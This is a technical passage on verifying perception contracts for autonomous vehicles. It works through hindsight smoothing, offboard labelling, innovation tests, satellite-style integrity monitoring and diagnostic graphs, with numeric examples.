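Suppose the forward pass places the vehicle at 21 m with a variance of 1, and predicts 19 m with a variance of 1.25 for the next step. Later data revise that prediction to 18 m with a variance of 0.5. Then A is 0.8, the smoothed estimate is 21 − 0.8 = 20.2 m, and the variance falls to 0.52. The 95% region shrinks from 19.0–23.0 m to 18.8–21.6 m. An earlier output of 25 m was undecided over the first region, because the contract allows outputs up to 25.8 m at a distance of 23 m. That output violates the contract at every distance in the smoothed region.

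*An Adaptive Online Smoother with Closed-Form Solutions and Information-Theoretic Lag Selection* (2024) describes a trade-off in choosing the lag, since a short lag can bias the estimate badly and a long one wastes storage for little gain. In a simulation with lags of up to 100 steps, *Ensemble transport smoothing. Part I* (2022) found that the error of its backward smoother levelled off as the lag grew. Fixed-lag smoothing is light enough to run on a small robot. The drone in *Aggressive Aerial Grasping using a Soft Drone with Onboard Perception* (2023) used it to combine recent camera estimates of its target and infer the target's speed, but the purpose was to grasp the target, not to check old estimates.

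The smoothed region depends on the same error assumptions as the filter's own region. The set-based form needs only bounds.

### The backward calculation with sets

Li, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Set-Membership Smoothing*, give the backward step for sets. Let Fₖ be the consistent set at step k. The smoothed set Sₖ is

Sₖ = {x ∈ Fₖ : the motion model can lead from x into Sₖ₊₁}

They prove that this is the smallest set guaranteed to contain the true state, given all the outputs and the bounds on the disturbances. It is never larger than the consistent set. But Fₖ uses output k, so a check of output k must again leave that output out.

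Take the camera that reads 1.3 times the true distance, and suppose it recovers when the vehicle is 4 m from the obstacle. It reported 26 m at a true distance of 20 m, and eight steps later it correctly reports 4 m. As before, the vehicle closes 2 m a step, give or take 0.1 m, without braking. If the contract holds for the last output, the vehicle is now between 3.5/1.1 = 3.18 m and 4.5/0.9 = 5 m away. Over eight steps it covered between 15.2 and 16.8 m, so at the time of the old output it was between

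3.18 + 15.2 = 18.38 m and 5 + 16.8 = 21.80 m

The largest output the contract allows anywhere in this interval is 1.1 × 21.80 + 0.5 = 24.48 m, so the output of 26 m is a proven violation. An old output of 23 m would also have been a violation, because its error of 3 m exceeds the 2.5 m allowed at the true distance of 20 m, but the check would leave it undecided because 23 m conforms at distances in the interval of 20.45 m or more. Old outputs between 19.1 and 20.7 m would count as satisfying the contract.

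The check uses the one good reading to prove that the first six of the eight wrong outputs that preceded it were violations. It leaves the two at 8 and 6 m undecided. The consistent-set test would have raised an alarm at least as early, because any contradiction between an old output and later ones also leaves its set empty. But only the backward calculation can identify which outputs were wrong, and it can do so only because it assumes the last one is correct.

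The disturbance limits how far back the calculation remains useful. If it were 0.3 m a step instead of 0.1 m, the reconstructed interval would run from 16.8 to 23.4 m, and even the 26 m output would be undecided. Waiting longer doesn't necessarily help. If the vehicle continued until it touched the obstacle and the camera reported 0 m, the reconstructed interval would still reach 21.6 m, too far to prove that 23 m was a violation. Each further step makes the later observation more accurate but adds another 0.1 m of uncertainty about the motion.

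### When the later output shares the error

The camera from the earlier example, which reads 4 m too long at every distance, reports 24 m at a true distance of 20 m and later 8 m at a true distance of 4 m. Working back from the 8 m output puts the earlier distance between 22.0 and 26.2 m. An output of 24 m conforms everywhere in that interval, so the check wrongly returns "satisfied", as the check over the Kalman filter's region did for this camera. The interval misses the true distance of 20 m because the later output doesn't conform either.

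A different sensor can supply a better anchor. *Learning Long-Range Perception Using Self-Supervision from Short-Range Sensors and Odometry* (2018) describes a robot with a camera and a few short-range sensors, such as bumpers. The robot tracks its own movement (odometry), so when a bumper gives an unambiguous reading, it can attach that reading to an image it took from farther away. The paper uses these pairs to train the camera's network, but they can also be used to check it. Suppose the vehicle has a switch that closes at exactly 2 m from the obstacle. If it closes now, the vehicle was between 19.1 and 20.9 m away nine steps earlier, where the contract allows outputs of at most 23.5 m. The output of 24 m at that step therefore provably violated the contract. Comparing the two sensors at the same moment could not have revealed this error, because the switch can't detect an obstacle beyond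 2 m.

The proof still depends on the motion model. If the wheels slip and the odometry records more distance than the vehicle covered, the reconstruction moves outwards, and the check may accept an output that was too long.

### Comparing the lag with the time left to brake

In the first example, the proof that 26 m was wrong arrives when the vehicle is 4 m from the obstacle, and the vehicle needs 10 m to stop. An error at true distance x that the check exposes k steps later still leaves room to stop if

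x − 2.1k ≥ s

where 2.1 m is the most the vehicle can cover in one step and s is the braking distance. Time spent computing the verdict and engaging the brakes counts as additional steps. For an error at 20 m, k can be at most 4. At 15 m, where the controller has to brake, it can be at most 2, and at 12 m even one step is too many. A lag of eight steps is short enough only for errors at 26.8 m or more. Since x is unknown during the run, engineers have to choose the lag in advance, for the shortest distance at which the alarm is still supposed to help.

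Even a verdict that arrives in time may add little to the braking decision. If the vehicle is within 15 m and the next output conforms, the controller brakes on that output without needing the check. If the next output is also wrong, the check cannot soundly reconstruct the earlier distance from it. During a run, the check is more useful when the vehicle is farther away. For example, the camera might report 50 m at a true distance of 40 m, where the contract allows at most 44.5 m, and then correctly report 38 m. That one step proves the violation, because the reconstructed interval for the earlier distance ends at 44.9 m, where the contract allows a report of at most 49.9 m, less than the reported 50 m. The vehicle still has at least 13 steps before its last chance to brake, so it can slow down or stop relying on the camera.

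Cheng (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, likewise warns that if a system processing ten frames a second overlooks an object for long enough before the alarm, full braking can no longer prevent a collision. *MarMot* (2023) measured the effect of delay by scoring several driving monitors as if each alarm took effect a number of frames late. On one dataset, a delay of 10 or 20 frames (one to two seconds) sharply reduced every monitor's score. On recordings from a small rover, MarMot's own score hardly changed with delays of up to 40 frames, though the scores of most other monitors fell steadily. The tolerable delay therefore depends on the vehicle and its surroundings as well as on the monitor.

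A late alarm also weakens the fallback guarantee of Sinha and colleagues. Their proof that a fallback plan remains available requires the perception error to stay within its bound at every step before the alarm. If a hindsight alarm lags by four steps, the proof may not apply for at least four steps before it, even if the vehicle can still stop.

### Consistency from frame to frame

The simplest hindsight check on whether an object detector correctly reported an object's presence looks for flicker. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020), developers set a time T, and the software flags any object that appears or vanishes for less than T seconds. If a detector reports a car in five frames, loses it in the sixth and finds it again in the seventh, it almost certainly missed the car in the sixth, but the monitor can flag the error only after the seventh frame.

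The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) lists more elaborate versions. One learns how the labels on detected objects normally change over successive frames. Another, for production lines, learns where an object in periodic motion should be at each moment and discards detections elsewhere. Researchers have also built formal languages for such rules. *PerceMon* (2021) monitors a stream of detections while the system runs, and *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) supplies tools for checking recordings. These tools assume that a tracker has given every object a unique identity throughout, but tracking is itself a perception task that can go wrong.

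Persistent errors pass all of these checks. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) models detectors whose misses carry over from frame to frame, such as when a distant black car absorbs most of the laser light. If the detector never finds the car, there is no flicker to detect. False detections can also persist. Ahuja and colleagues describe ghost tracks, which are false detections on walls and other fixed structures that pass tests of motion because they are consistent over time. MotionSync needs a second network, which classifies individual laser points, to remove them.

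Some temporal monitors avoid the delay by using only past and present frames. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes one trained to recognise, from a laser detector's internal signals, when the detector is missing an object in the road corridor ahead. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen faulty frame above a randomly chosen sound one, was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used a single frame. When set to catch 95% of the faulty frames, it also flagged 76% of the sound ones. About 15% of the 6,019 test frames were faulty, so it raised more than four false alarms for each correct one. The paper presents the monitor as a lightweight supervisory signal, not a standalone safety guarantee.

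### Offboard labelling of driving logs

After a drive, software no longer has to keep up in real time and can use the whole recording to work out where objects were. Engineers call this offboard labelling because it runs in a data centre rather than on the vehicle. They have used it mainly to save the cost of human annotation, but the labels can also serve as a reference for judging what the vehicle perceived.

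*Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) established the approach at Waymo. A detector locates objects in each frame of a laser recording, and a tracker links the detections of the same object. The system then combines all of that object's laser points from the entire recording. If the object never moved, one network fits a single box to the combined points. If it moved, another network refines its box in each frame using the frames before and after.

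They also varied how many frames the refinement could use. The table gives the share of vehicle boxes whose overlap with the human-labeled box was more than 70% of the volume the two boxes covered together.

| Frames used | Static vehicles | Moving vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Two before, two after | 79.6% | 84.3% |
| Five before, five after | 80.5% | 85.1% |
| Whole track | 82.3% | 85.7% |

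For moving vehicles, adding two frames (0.2 seconds at the recordings' ten frames a second) on either side gave about three quarters of the total gain, so a short fixed lag could capture much of the benefit. The gain for static vehicles grew more slowly as the window widened, perhaps because new viewpoints come only as the recording car drives past. The figures don't isolate the benefit of future frames, since each larger window also adds past frames that an onboard system could have used.

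The automatic labels came close to human quality. Three experienced annotators independently relabelled five recordings, and at 70% overlap their average precision, a score that penalises both missed and false detections, was 86.5, against 85.4 for the automatic labels. At 80% overlap, the humans scored only 60.5 and the software 56.9, mostly because of differences in height. The comparison is small, but it shows that the official labels are not the true state either, since careful annotators often disagree with them when 80% overlap is required. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) measured position errors in metres on the same five recordings and found that the offboard boxes had errors similar to those of human labels, while a baseline onboard detector had a clearly higher average error.

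Later systems make more use of backward tracking. The tracker in *Once Detected, Never Lost* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) runs forward and backward through a recording, so one clear detection is enough to recover an object's complete track. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) uses past and future detections to label the nuPlan driving dataset. *MonoSOWA* (2025) applies the idea to single-camera recordings by tracking each object from several frames before the labelled frame to several frames after it.

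MotionSync offers the clearest measurement of what later frames contribute, because it leaves the onboard tracker unchanged and adds a backward pass. This pass applies the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother, then fills gaps in the tracks, rejecting any fill that would require an impossible acceleration. On held-out KITTI recordings, the number of broken tracks fell from 449 to 68, and the number of confusions between objects fell from 68 to 15. The smoother alone reduced the broken tracks only to 351. When Ahuja and colleagues switched off the acceleration test, more gaps disappeared but confusions increased, because some of the fills were wrong. They also trained a detector on 10% human labels and 90% automatic labels. The detector scored 62.4 when the automatic labels came from the backward pass and 59.1 when they came from the onboard tracker alone.

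These projects evaluate labels and trackers; none tests a perception contract, though doing so would take little more work. Suppose an offboard label is accurate to within 0.3 m and gives a distance of 20 m. The true distance then lies between 19.7 and 20.3 m. The contract allows an output of at most 22.8 m for any distance in that range, so the output of 23 m, which the backward calculation left undecided, is now a proven violation. The 0.3 m bound is difficult to establish because published evaluations give average scores, not limits that hold for every label. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) shows how to obtain at least a statistical limit. It measured the errors of trajectories from aerial recordings against manually labelled distances and worked out the resulting errors in spacing and speed. It then used these separate trajectories to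 examine an automatically labelled dataset.

Offboard labels can also miss objects. As Ahuja and colleagues note, refinement can't create detections that the detector never made. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) reports that one established labelling system discards cyclists during refinement, so an audit against those labels would never find a missed cyclist. Human labels can be incomplete too. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in 32 of 46 scenes examined from a public Lyft dataset, including unlabelled vehicles close to the car and in plain view.

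### Estimating conformance from fleet logs

An audit can show whether the contract still holds for the fleet, though it can't help the vehicle that made the error. Engineers could draw one output at random from each approach, reconstruct the distance without using that output, and count the verdicts in each band of distances. One output per approach is advisable because successive frames share their errors. The clocks must also agree. If the distance changes by 2 m per step, a time stamp that is off by one step shifts the comparison by 2 m, which is most of the 2.5 m tolerance at 20 m. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) notes that dating both the output and the reference to the moment of the sensor reading hides the computing delay. Dating the output to the moment the driving software received it includes that delay.

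The audit receives a biased sample of records. Suppose the camera violates the contract in 50 of 1,000 approaches. A fallback cuts short 40 of these and 10 of the others, and none of the 50 interrupted approaches yields a later view good enough for a verdict. Only 10 of the 950 completed approaches contain a violation, so the rate calculated from the logs is 1.1%, while the real rate is 5%. Crashes remove records in the same way. Reports by people add a different bias. *Failing to Learn* (2017) explains that test drivers easily notice a false detection that makes the car brake unnecessarily, but not an object the car missed.

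A cautious audit calculates the violation rate twice, counting the undecided cases first as conforming and then as violations. In this example, the rate in the sample is between 1% (10 proven violations) and 6% (those plus the 50 interrupted approaches). Using the higher rate, Hoeffding's inequality for 1,000 independent approaches gives a conformance rate of at least 94 − 4.8 = 89.2% with 99% confidence. This bound holds only for conditions like those in the logs and only if every reconstruction contains the true distance, so a shared offset would invalidate it.

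*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a closely related audit, of a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Later recordings show whether the monitor was right to allow a manoeuvre. They can't show whether an intervention such as braking was necessary, because it changes what happens next, and the vehicle might have stayed safe without it. An analyst then has to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, and the answer depends on the simulation. Conformance is easier to judge in that it needs no such simulation, because later braking can't change where the vehicle was at the time of the output. Braking only removes the close views, which makes the reconstruction of that position less precise. If the vehicle stops at 12 m, the upper limit of the best reconstruction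 of its position at 20 m is 22.3 m instead of 21.8 m, and an old output of 25 m changes from a proven violation to an undecided case.

Salako and Muhammad also show that logs which record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the analyst tries to use them conservatively. For a state-dependent bound, a log that records only "violated" or "satisfied" has a similar defect, because it does not show whether the violations occurred at 80 m or at 10 m. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that 70% to 84% of the object tracks that several detectors missed were in its safe category, based on how hard the car would have had to brake, so a raw count of violations is a poor measure of danger.

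Late verdicts can also adjust the error bound while the fleet is driving. Online conformal prediction does this by enlarging its regions after a miss and shrinking them after successes. If a verdict takes many steps to arrive, conditions may have changed, so *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines whether the information is still useful by then. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds that a system may be able to store only some of its predictions while they await verdicts, and has to choose which. Some decisions never receive a verdict, and *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) addresses this by letting the system request a label instead of making a prediction.

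*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which addresses document retrieval by language models, proves that its guarantee still holds when labels arrive late if the delays are independent of the outcomes. A fallback triggered by bad perception breaks this condition, because the outputs most likely to violate the contract are then the least likely to be judged.

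## Checking through other measurable quantities

A verdict that arrives later cannot help a vehicle that has to decide now whether to brake. For that decision the vehicle needs something it can measure at once, such as the gap between the camera's output and a prediction, or between the camera and a radar. These indirect observables are evidence about the contract only if someone has established how they relate to the perception error. For an observable s with an alarm threshold τ, two relations would be worth proving:

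- **An alarm proves a violation:** whenever s > τ, the error exceeds the contract's bound.
- **Silence proves conformance:** whenever s ≤ τ, the error is within the bound.

Either can hold without the other. If engineers can prove neither, they can still measure how often the alarm is right on data with known true states. Sinha and colleagues did this for their anomaly score, but the result covered only faults like those in the recorded data.

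### Filter innovations

A Kalman filter predicts each output before it arrives. The innovation is the difference between the output and the prediction, ν = y − x̂⁻. Its expected variance is S = P⁻ + R, the variance of the prediction plus that of the camera's error. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) and the normalised estimation error squared (NEES) are

NIS = ν²/S

NEES = (x − x̂)²/P

where x̂ is the estimate after the update and P its variance. With several coordinates, the inverse of a covariance matrix replaces the division, as in νᵀS⁻¹ν. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that NEES requires the true state, so engineers can compute it only in simulation or with an external reference. NIS requires only the observations. If the filter's assumptions hold, both follow chi-squared distributions,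 which describe sums of squared standard normal variables. For a single distance, both then average 1 and exceed 3.84 in 5% of cases.

Suppose the filter predicts 20 m with P⁻ = 1 and R = 1.56, so that S = 2.56. An output of 25 m gives a NIS of 9.8 and triggers the alarm, while an output of 23 m gives 3.5 and passes.

A low NIS does not imply a low NEES. Let b = y − x be the camera's error and p = x̂⁻ − x the error of the prediction. Then

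ν = b − p

so the innovation is zero whenever the two errors are equal, however large they are. The filter tends towards this state by itself, as it did with the camera that reads 4 m too long. If the prediction is correct until that fault begins and there are no other errors, NIS is 6.2 at the first wrong output, which triggers the alarm, and NEES is 4.0. By the sixth wrong output, NIS has fallen to 0.04 and NEES has risen to 24. If the filter had taken its starting point from the faulty camera, it would never have raised an alarm. A monitor with access only to NIS can therefore find nothing wrong with a filter that greatly overstates its own accuracy.

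Averaging over time makes the test more sensitive. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) recommends averaging NIS over a window of recent measurements for online use. For a steady fault, however, it can be better to average the innovations, because squaring discards their sign. For example, suppose the camera that reads 1.3 times the true distance approaches from 20 m, and a filter with the variances above starts from its first output. NIS never exceeds 0.9, so neither the single values nor their average looks suspicious. But every innovation is negative, because the outputs fall faster than the filter predicts. The mean of n innovations should lie within 1.96√(S/n) of zero in 95% of cases. After seven innovations the limit is 1.19 m and the mean is −1.21 m, so this test raises an alarm one step before the consistent-set test. Unlike an empty consistent set, this alarm is not proof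 of a fault, because a sound camera would also trigger it occasionally.

The threshold in these tests comes from the assumed variances P⁻ and R, not from the contract. If the vehicle is at 18 m when the filter predicts 20 m, an output of 23 m is wrong by 5 m, more than twice the 2.3 m allowed, but it passes with a NIS of 3.5. If the vehicle is at 22 m and the prediction is still 20 m, an output of 23.2 m is wrong by only 1.2 m, well within the contract, but it triggers the alarm. To relate the innovation ν to the contract, engineers need a limit on the prediction error p, because the camera's error is between |ν| − |p| and |ν| + |p|. That limit has to come from a source other than the camera, as with any region used for a verdict.

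### Redundant measurements in satellite navigation

A satellite receiver computes four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, from measured distances to satellites. Four satellites are enough for a solution. With more, the receiver can also check whether the distances are consistent with each other, which aviation calls receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). According to Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?*, the check needs at least five satellites, and six for the receiver to remove a faulty one from the solution.

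Navipedia's *RAIM* (2011) defines integrity as the capability to warn users in time when they should not use the service. For some landing approaches, ARAIM TSG's *ARAIM milestone 2 report* requires the warning to reach the pilot within six seconds. Navipedia treats accuracy as a description of the system as a whole, and integrity as a criterion for deciding in real time whether to use it. That decision involves the alert limit, which is the largest tolerable error, and the protection level, which the receiver computes for its current situation. The protection level bounds the error with a stated probability, even if a fault has escaped detection. An error above the alert limit without a warning is called hazardously misleading information.

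If the protection level is below the alert limit, the crew may use the system. Otherwise they must switch to other instruments, even if the actual error is small.

As an example of the fault test, suppose four equally weighted sensors measure the distance to the obstacle. The best estimate is the mean of their measurements, and the residuals are the differences between the measurements and the mean. If one sensor reads 3 m too long and the others are exact, the mean is 0.75 m too long. One residual is then 2.25 m and the other three are −0.75 m, so the squared residuals add up to 6.75 m². If all four sensors read 3 m too long, the mean is also 3 m too long and every residual is zero.

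| Errors of the four sensors (m) | Shift of the mean (m) | Sum of squared residuals (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 6.75 |
| 3, 3, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 3, 3, 3, 0 | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |

Three faulty sensors leave the same squared residual as one, although they shift the mean three times as far. The reason is that the squared errors split into two parts:

sum of squared errors = 4 × shift² + sum of squared residuals

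A fault can be split into a part that changes only the state estimate and a part that changes only the residuals. Bruvik and colleagues give the general form of the residual for linear measurements as r = (I − HH†)(v + f), where H describes how the measurements depend on the state, H† turns measurements into an estimate, v is the noise and f is the fault. Any part of the fault that a change of state could also have produced does not appear in r.

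### From residuals to a protection level

The part that drops out can be arbitrarily large, so without assumptions about which measurements may fail, the protection level is infinite. RAIM therefore works from a list of fault hypotheses, each with a probability. The protection level is the smallest ℓ for which the total probability of the event

|x̂ − x| > ℓ and ‖r‖ < τ

over all hypotheses stays within a fixed risk budget. In the residual-based method that Bruvik and colleagues use, the calculation has four steps:

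1. Set the threshold τ so that noise alone rarely triggers an alarm.
2. For each hypothesis, find the fault direction that shifts the estimate most for a given residual. This ratio of shift to residual is the slope.
3. Find the residual size λ at which a fault still escapes the test with the permitted probability.
4. Multiply λ by the largest slope and add a margin for ordinary noise.

Suppose each of the four distance sensors has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 m, and only one sensor can fail at a time. A fault of size f shifts the mean by f/4 and leaves a residual of length 0.87f, so the slope is 0.29. If the engineers accept a 5% rate of false alarms and a 5% rate of misses, λ is 4.14 m. The noise of the mean has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, which calls for a margin of 0.98 m at 95%. The protection level is

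0.29 × 4.14 + 0.98 ≈ 2.2 m

Aviation uses far smaller probabilities, which make the level larger. The fault hypotheses affect it even more. If two sensors can fail together, the slope is 0.5 and the level rises to 3.1 m. If three can, the level is 4.6 m, and if four can, no finite level exists.

A protection level is closer to a contract check than an innovation test is, because it bounds the error itself. If the controller in the running example used the mean of the four sensors as its output, the contract's tolerance would replace the alert limit. Aviation fixes the alert limit in advance, but the contract's tolerance depends on the true distance, which may be as much as one protection level below the estimate x̂, so the level must be at most (0.5 + 0.1x̂)/1.1. A level of 2.2 m meets this condition only when the estimate is about 19 m or more, so the vehicle would lose its assurance just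 before the last 15 m, where it has to brake.

### Runway corners in place of satellites

A picture of a runway contains a similar redundancy. Its four corners have eight pixel coordinates, while the aircraft's pose has only six unknowns. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use the two surplus measurements to test a neural network:

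1. The network predicts where each corner lies in the image, with an uncertainty for each coordinate.
2. A solver finds the pose that best fits these predictions to the surveyed positions of the real corners.
3. The program calculates where the corners would appear from that pose and compares this with the network's predictions.
4. If the differences are too large for the stated uncertainties, it rejects the whole set.

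The network was trained on 10,093 images of runway approaches and had an average error of 0.8 pixels on 1,261 validation images. On those validation images, the test statistic closely followed the chi-squared distribution predicted by theory. Valentin and colleagues then imitated a mistake the network had made by altering its predictions to place the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The statistics for the altered predictions were clearly separate from the normal ones, because no pose fits a runway of the wrong length.

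Valentin and colleagues tested only this kind of fault, and every image had already been cropped to show the whole runway. The test also relies on the network's own uncertainties, which were slightly too small. They suggest enlarging these by about 20% for safety-critical use. Enlarging them too much would hide faults, because the same difference would then look less unusual.

They also state that the test becomes weaker as the errors at different corners become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. For example, if all four corners shift sideways in the image by the same amount, the picture is almost as consistent with an aircraft pointing in a slightly different direction. The same problem arises when four sensors all read 3 m too long.

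Bruvik and colleagues, from the same research group, added the protection levels. They simulated a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with random errors of one pixel. From 1 km away, the protection level along the approach path was over 400 m with the four corners as reference points. It fell to about 32 m with 20 points and below 26 m with 30. A tolerance of 0.5 + 0.1x would be 100.5 m at that distance, so a system with four corners would be unavailable under such a contract even if its actual error were a few metres, while one with 20 points could operate.

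The along-path level is so large because moving along the approach path changes the image in nearly the same way as a small change of pitch. If another instrument supplies the aircraft's orientation, only three unknowns remain, and the level at 2 km drops from over 700 m to below 140 m. But this calculation treats the orientation as exact, so it leaves out the other instrument's error.

With four corners and six unknowns, the method can cover faults in only one corner at a time, because the remaining corners must be enough to determine the pose. The residual test detected the misplaced far end in Valentin's test, which involves two corners, but a protection level for four corners would not cover two-corner faults in general.

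How often two corners fail together is also uncertain. Satellite operators have records of past faults, but no such records exist for networks that locate runway corners. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and they leave measuring the real rate to future work. Under this assumption, two or more of the four corners fail together about 6 times in 100 million, far below the total risk budget of 1 in 100,000. But glare or a worn marking can affect neighbouring corners together. If only a tenth of all faults involved a second corner, two corners would fail together about 4 times in 100,000. This exceeds the whole budget, so the method could not give any protection level. The additional points help with random noise and single faults, but they come from the same image and network, so one cause can affect several of them.

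### How far two conforming sensors can disagree

With two sensors, there is a simple limit on disagreement. Let ε₁(x) and ε₂(x) be their error bounds. If both sensors conform, then

|y₁ − y₂| ≤ |y₁ − x| + |x − y₂| ≤ ε₁(x) + ε₂(x)

If both sensors follow the contract of the running example, their outputs can differ by at most 1 + 0.2x. The vehicle does not know the true distance x, but it can check whether the preimages of the two outputs overlap. If the first sensor reports 20 m, the second must report between 15.5 and 25.6 m. Any other output proves that at least one sensor has violated its contract. This check needs no motion model, but it assumes that both sensors measure the same point at the same moment.

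The comparison cannot show which sensor is wrong. An engineer can settle this by trusting one of them as a reference, but the reference has an error too. Suppose a radar is accurate to within 1 m and the vehicle is 20 m from the obstacle. The radar may report 21 m, which leaves true distances between 20 and 22 m possible. At 22 m, the contract would allow a camera output of 24.7 m, so the comparison may miss camera errors between 2.5 and 4.7 m, which violate the contract. With constant bounds ε₁ for the camera and ε₂ for the reference, the comparison is certain to detect a camera error only if the error exceeds ε₁ + 2ε₂. A reference with half the accuracy required of the camera would therefore be of little use.

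The radar's 1 m bound is also a perception contract, and the vehicle cannot check it directly either. If a strong echo from a metal sign beside the road causes a 6 m radar error, the check reports a fault in the camera even though the camera is working correctly. A third sensor could reveal the mistake, unless the sign misleads it too.

### Diagnostic graphs

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) presents a method for combining many such comparisons. A diagnostic graph has one node for each way a component can fail and one for each test, with links from each test to the failures that could affect it. An algorithm then searches for the failures that best explain the test results.

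Suppose a camera, a laser scanner and a radar measure the same distance, and software compares each pair. The camera disagrees with both other sensors, which agree with each other. The simplest explanation is a faulty camera, but the other two sensors could share an error. The camera is certain to be at fault only if at most one sensor can be wrong at a time.

Antonante and colleagues call a graph κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify the faults correctly as long as there are no more than κ of them. The concept comes from work in the 1960s on computers with several processors that test one another, and Antonante, Spivak and Carlone had applied it to perception in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020). The value of κ depends on how reliable the tests are:

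- **OR:** the test fails exactly when at least one of the failures it covers is present.
- **Weak-OR:** the same, except that the result can be anything when all the failures it covers are present, as when two sensors are wrong in the same way.
- **Weaker-OR:** the test passes when no failure is present, and its result can be anything otherwise.

The method was applied in a simulator to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo detects obstacles with a camera, a laser scanner and a radar, and a fusion module merges the results. Each of the four outputs can miss an obstacle or report one that isn't there, misplace an obstacle by more than 2.5 m, or give it the wrong class. Eighteen tests compare the outputs in pairs for these three problems. The graph is 5-diagnosable if the tests behave like OR, 3-diagnosable with Weak-OR, and 0-diagnosable with Weaker-OR, which means there is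 no guarantee in that last case.

The position tests do not satisfy even the weakest of these definitions. They fail when two outputs place the same obstacle at least 2.5 m apart, which is also the size of error that counts as a fault. If two sensors are wrong by 1.3 m in opposite directions, their outputs are 2.6 m apart, so the test fails although neither sensor is faulty. If one sensor is wrong by 3 m and the other by 1 m in the same direction, their outputs are 2 m apart, so the test passes although the first sensor is faulty. By the triangle inequality, the threshold would have to be 5 m to rule out false alarms, and a faulty sensor could then be wrong by up to 7.5 m without failing the test. The 2.5 m limit is also the same at every distance, whereas the contract in the running example allows an error of 2.5 m at 20 m but only 1 m at 5 m.

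Half of the tests involve the fusion module, whose output depends on the sensors it is compared with. If a laser scanner error passes through fusion unchanged, the scanner and the fusion module will not disagree. The values 5 and 3 therefore describe an idealised version of the system. Antonante and colleagues recognise that practical tests are unreliable and also model them with probabilities learned from examples.

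They evaluated this probabilistic version on driving scenes such as an overturned truck, a hidden pedestrian and a cyclist at an intersection. On the 165 test samples, it classified 93.3% of the individual failure modes correctly, including 96.7% of those in the outputs and 83.0% of those in the modules. The graph has 16 failure modes, so it made about one error per sample on average, and the system took a sample every 0.3 seconds. The 93.3% includes faults correctly classified as absent. The method found 67% of the faults that were present, and 85% of the faults it reported were real.

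A much simpler rule, raising an alarm whenever any test failed, worked better for deciding only whether anything was wrong. It was right in 89.1% of samples, compared with 76.7% for the probabilistic method, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A vehicle that will brake for any fault may therefore gain little from identifying which component failed.

In a separate simulation, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 m/s and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. In ten more runs at various times of day and in different weather, the alarm came on average 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. The car would have had time to brake, but the monitor was not connected to the brakes.

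The first alarm stopped as the car approached and the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the laser scanner's. Neither the laser scanner nor the camera detected the deer, so for a few metres both showed a clear road and the monitor reported no fault. A system that cancelled its braking when the alarm stopped would have accelerated towards the deer. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test could take into account that an obstacle is unlikely to vanish when it leaves a sensor's field of view.

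### Shared errors and quantities with no second measurement

The missed deer is an example of common-mode error, an error shared by the sources being compared. In another example, from Antonante and colleagues, two image classifiers trained on similar data may both assign the same wrong label. Using different kinds of sensors helps with glare or a bad training set, but heavy spray can disturb a camera and a laser scanner together.

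If labelled recordings are available, engineers can measure how much a shared error weakens the comparison. Suppose two sensors have errors e₁ and e₂ with the same variance and a correlation ρ. The correlation between one sensor's error and the disagreement is then

corr(e₁, e₁ − e₂) = √((1 − ρ)/2)

If the errors are independent, this is 0.71, so the disagreement accounts for half of the variance in the sensor's error. At ρ = 0.9 it is 0.22, and the disagreement accounts for only 5% of the variance. At ρ = 1 the sensors never disagree. Good agreement in ordinary driving may therefore come from two accurate sensors or from two that make the same mistakes. The error correlation ρ can also differ between clear weather and spray, so a value from one set of recordings may not hold in the conditions where the comparison matters most.

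Some quantities have no second measurement. A radar cannot read painted lane markings, so it cannot check a camera's estimate of the distance to the lane centre. Physical limits can provide a partial check. For a laser scanner that estimates its own movement, Antonante and colleagues propose rejecting movements that the vehicle could not have made and counting how many landmarks line up afterwards. These tests can expose a gross error, but an estimated movement that is 5% too long is still physically possible. Some algorithms also certify that they have found the best fit to their data, but the result will still be wrong if the data are wrong.

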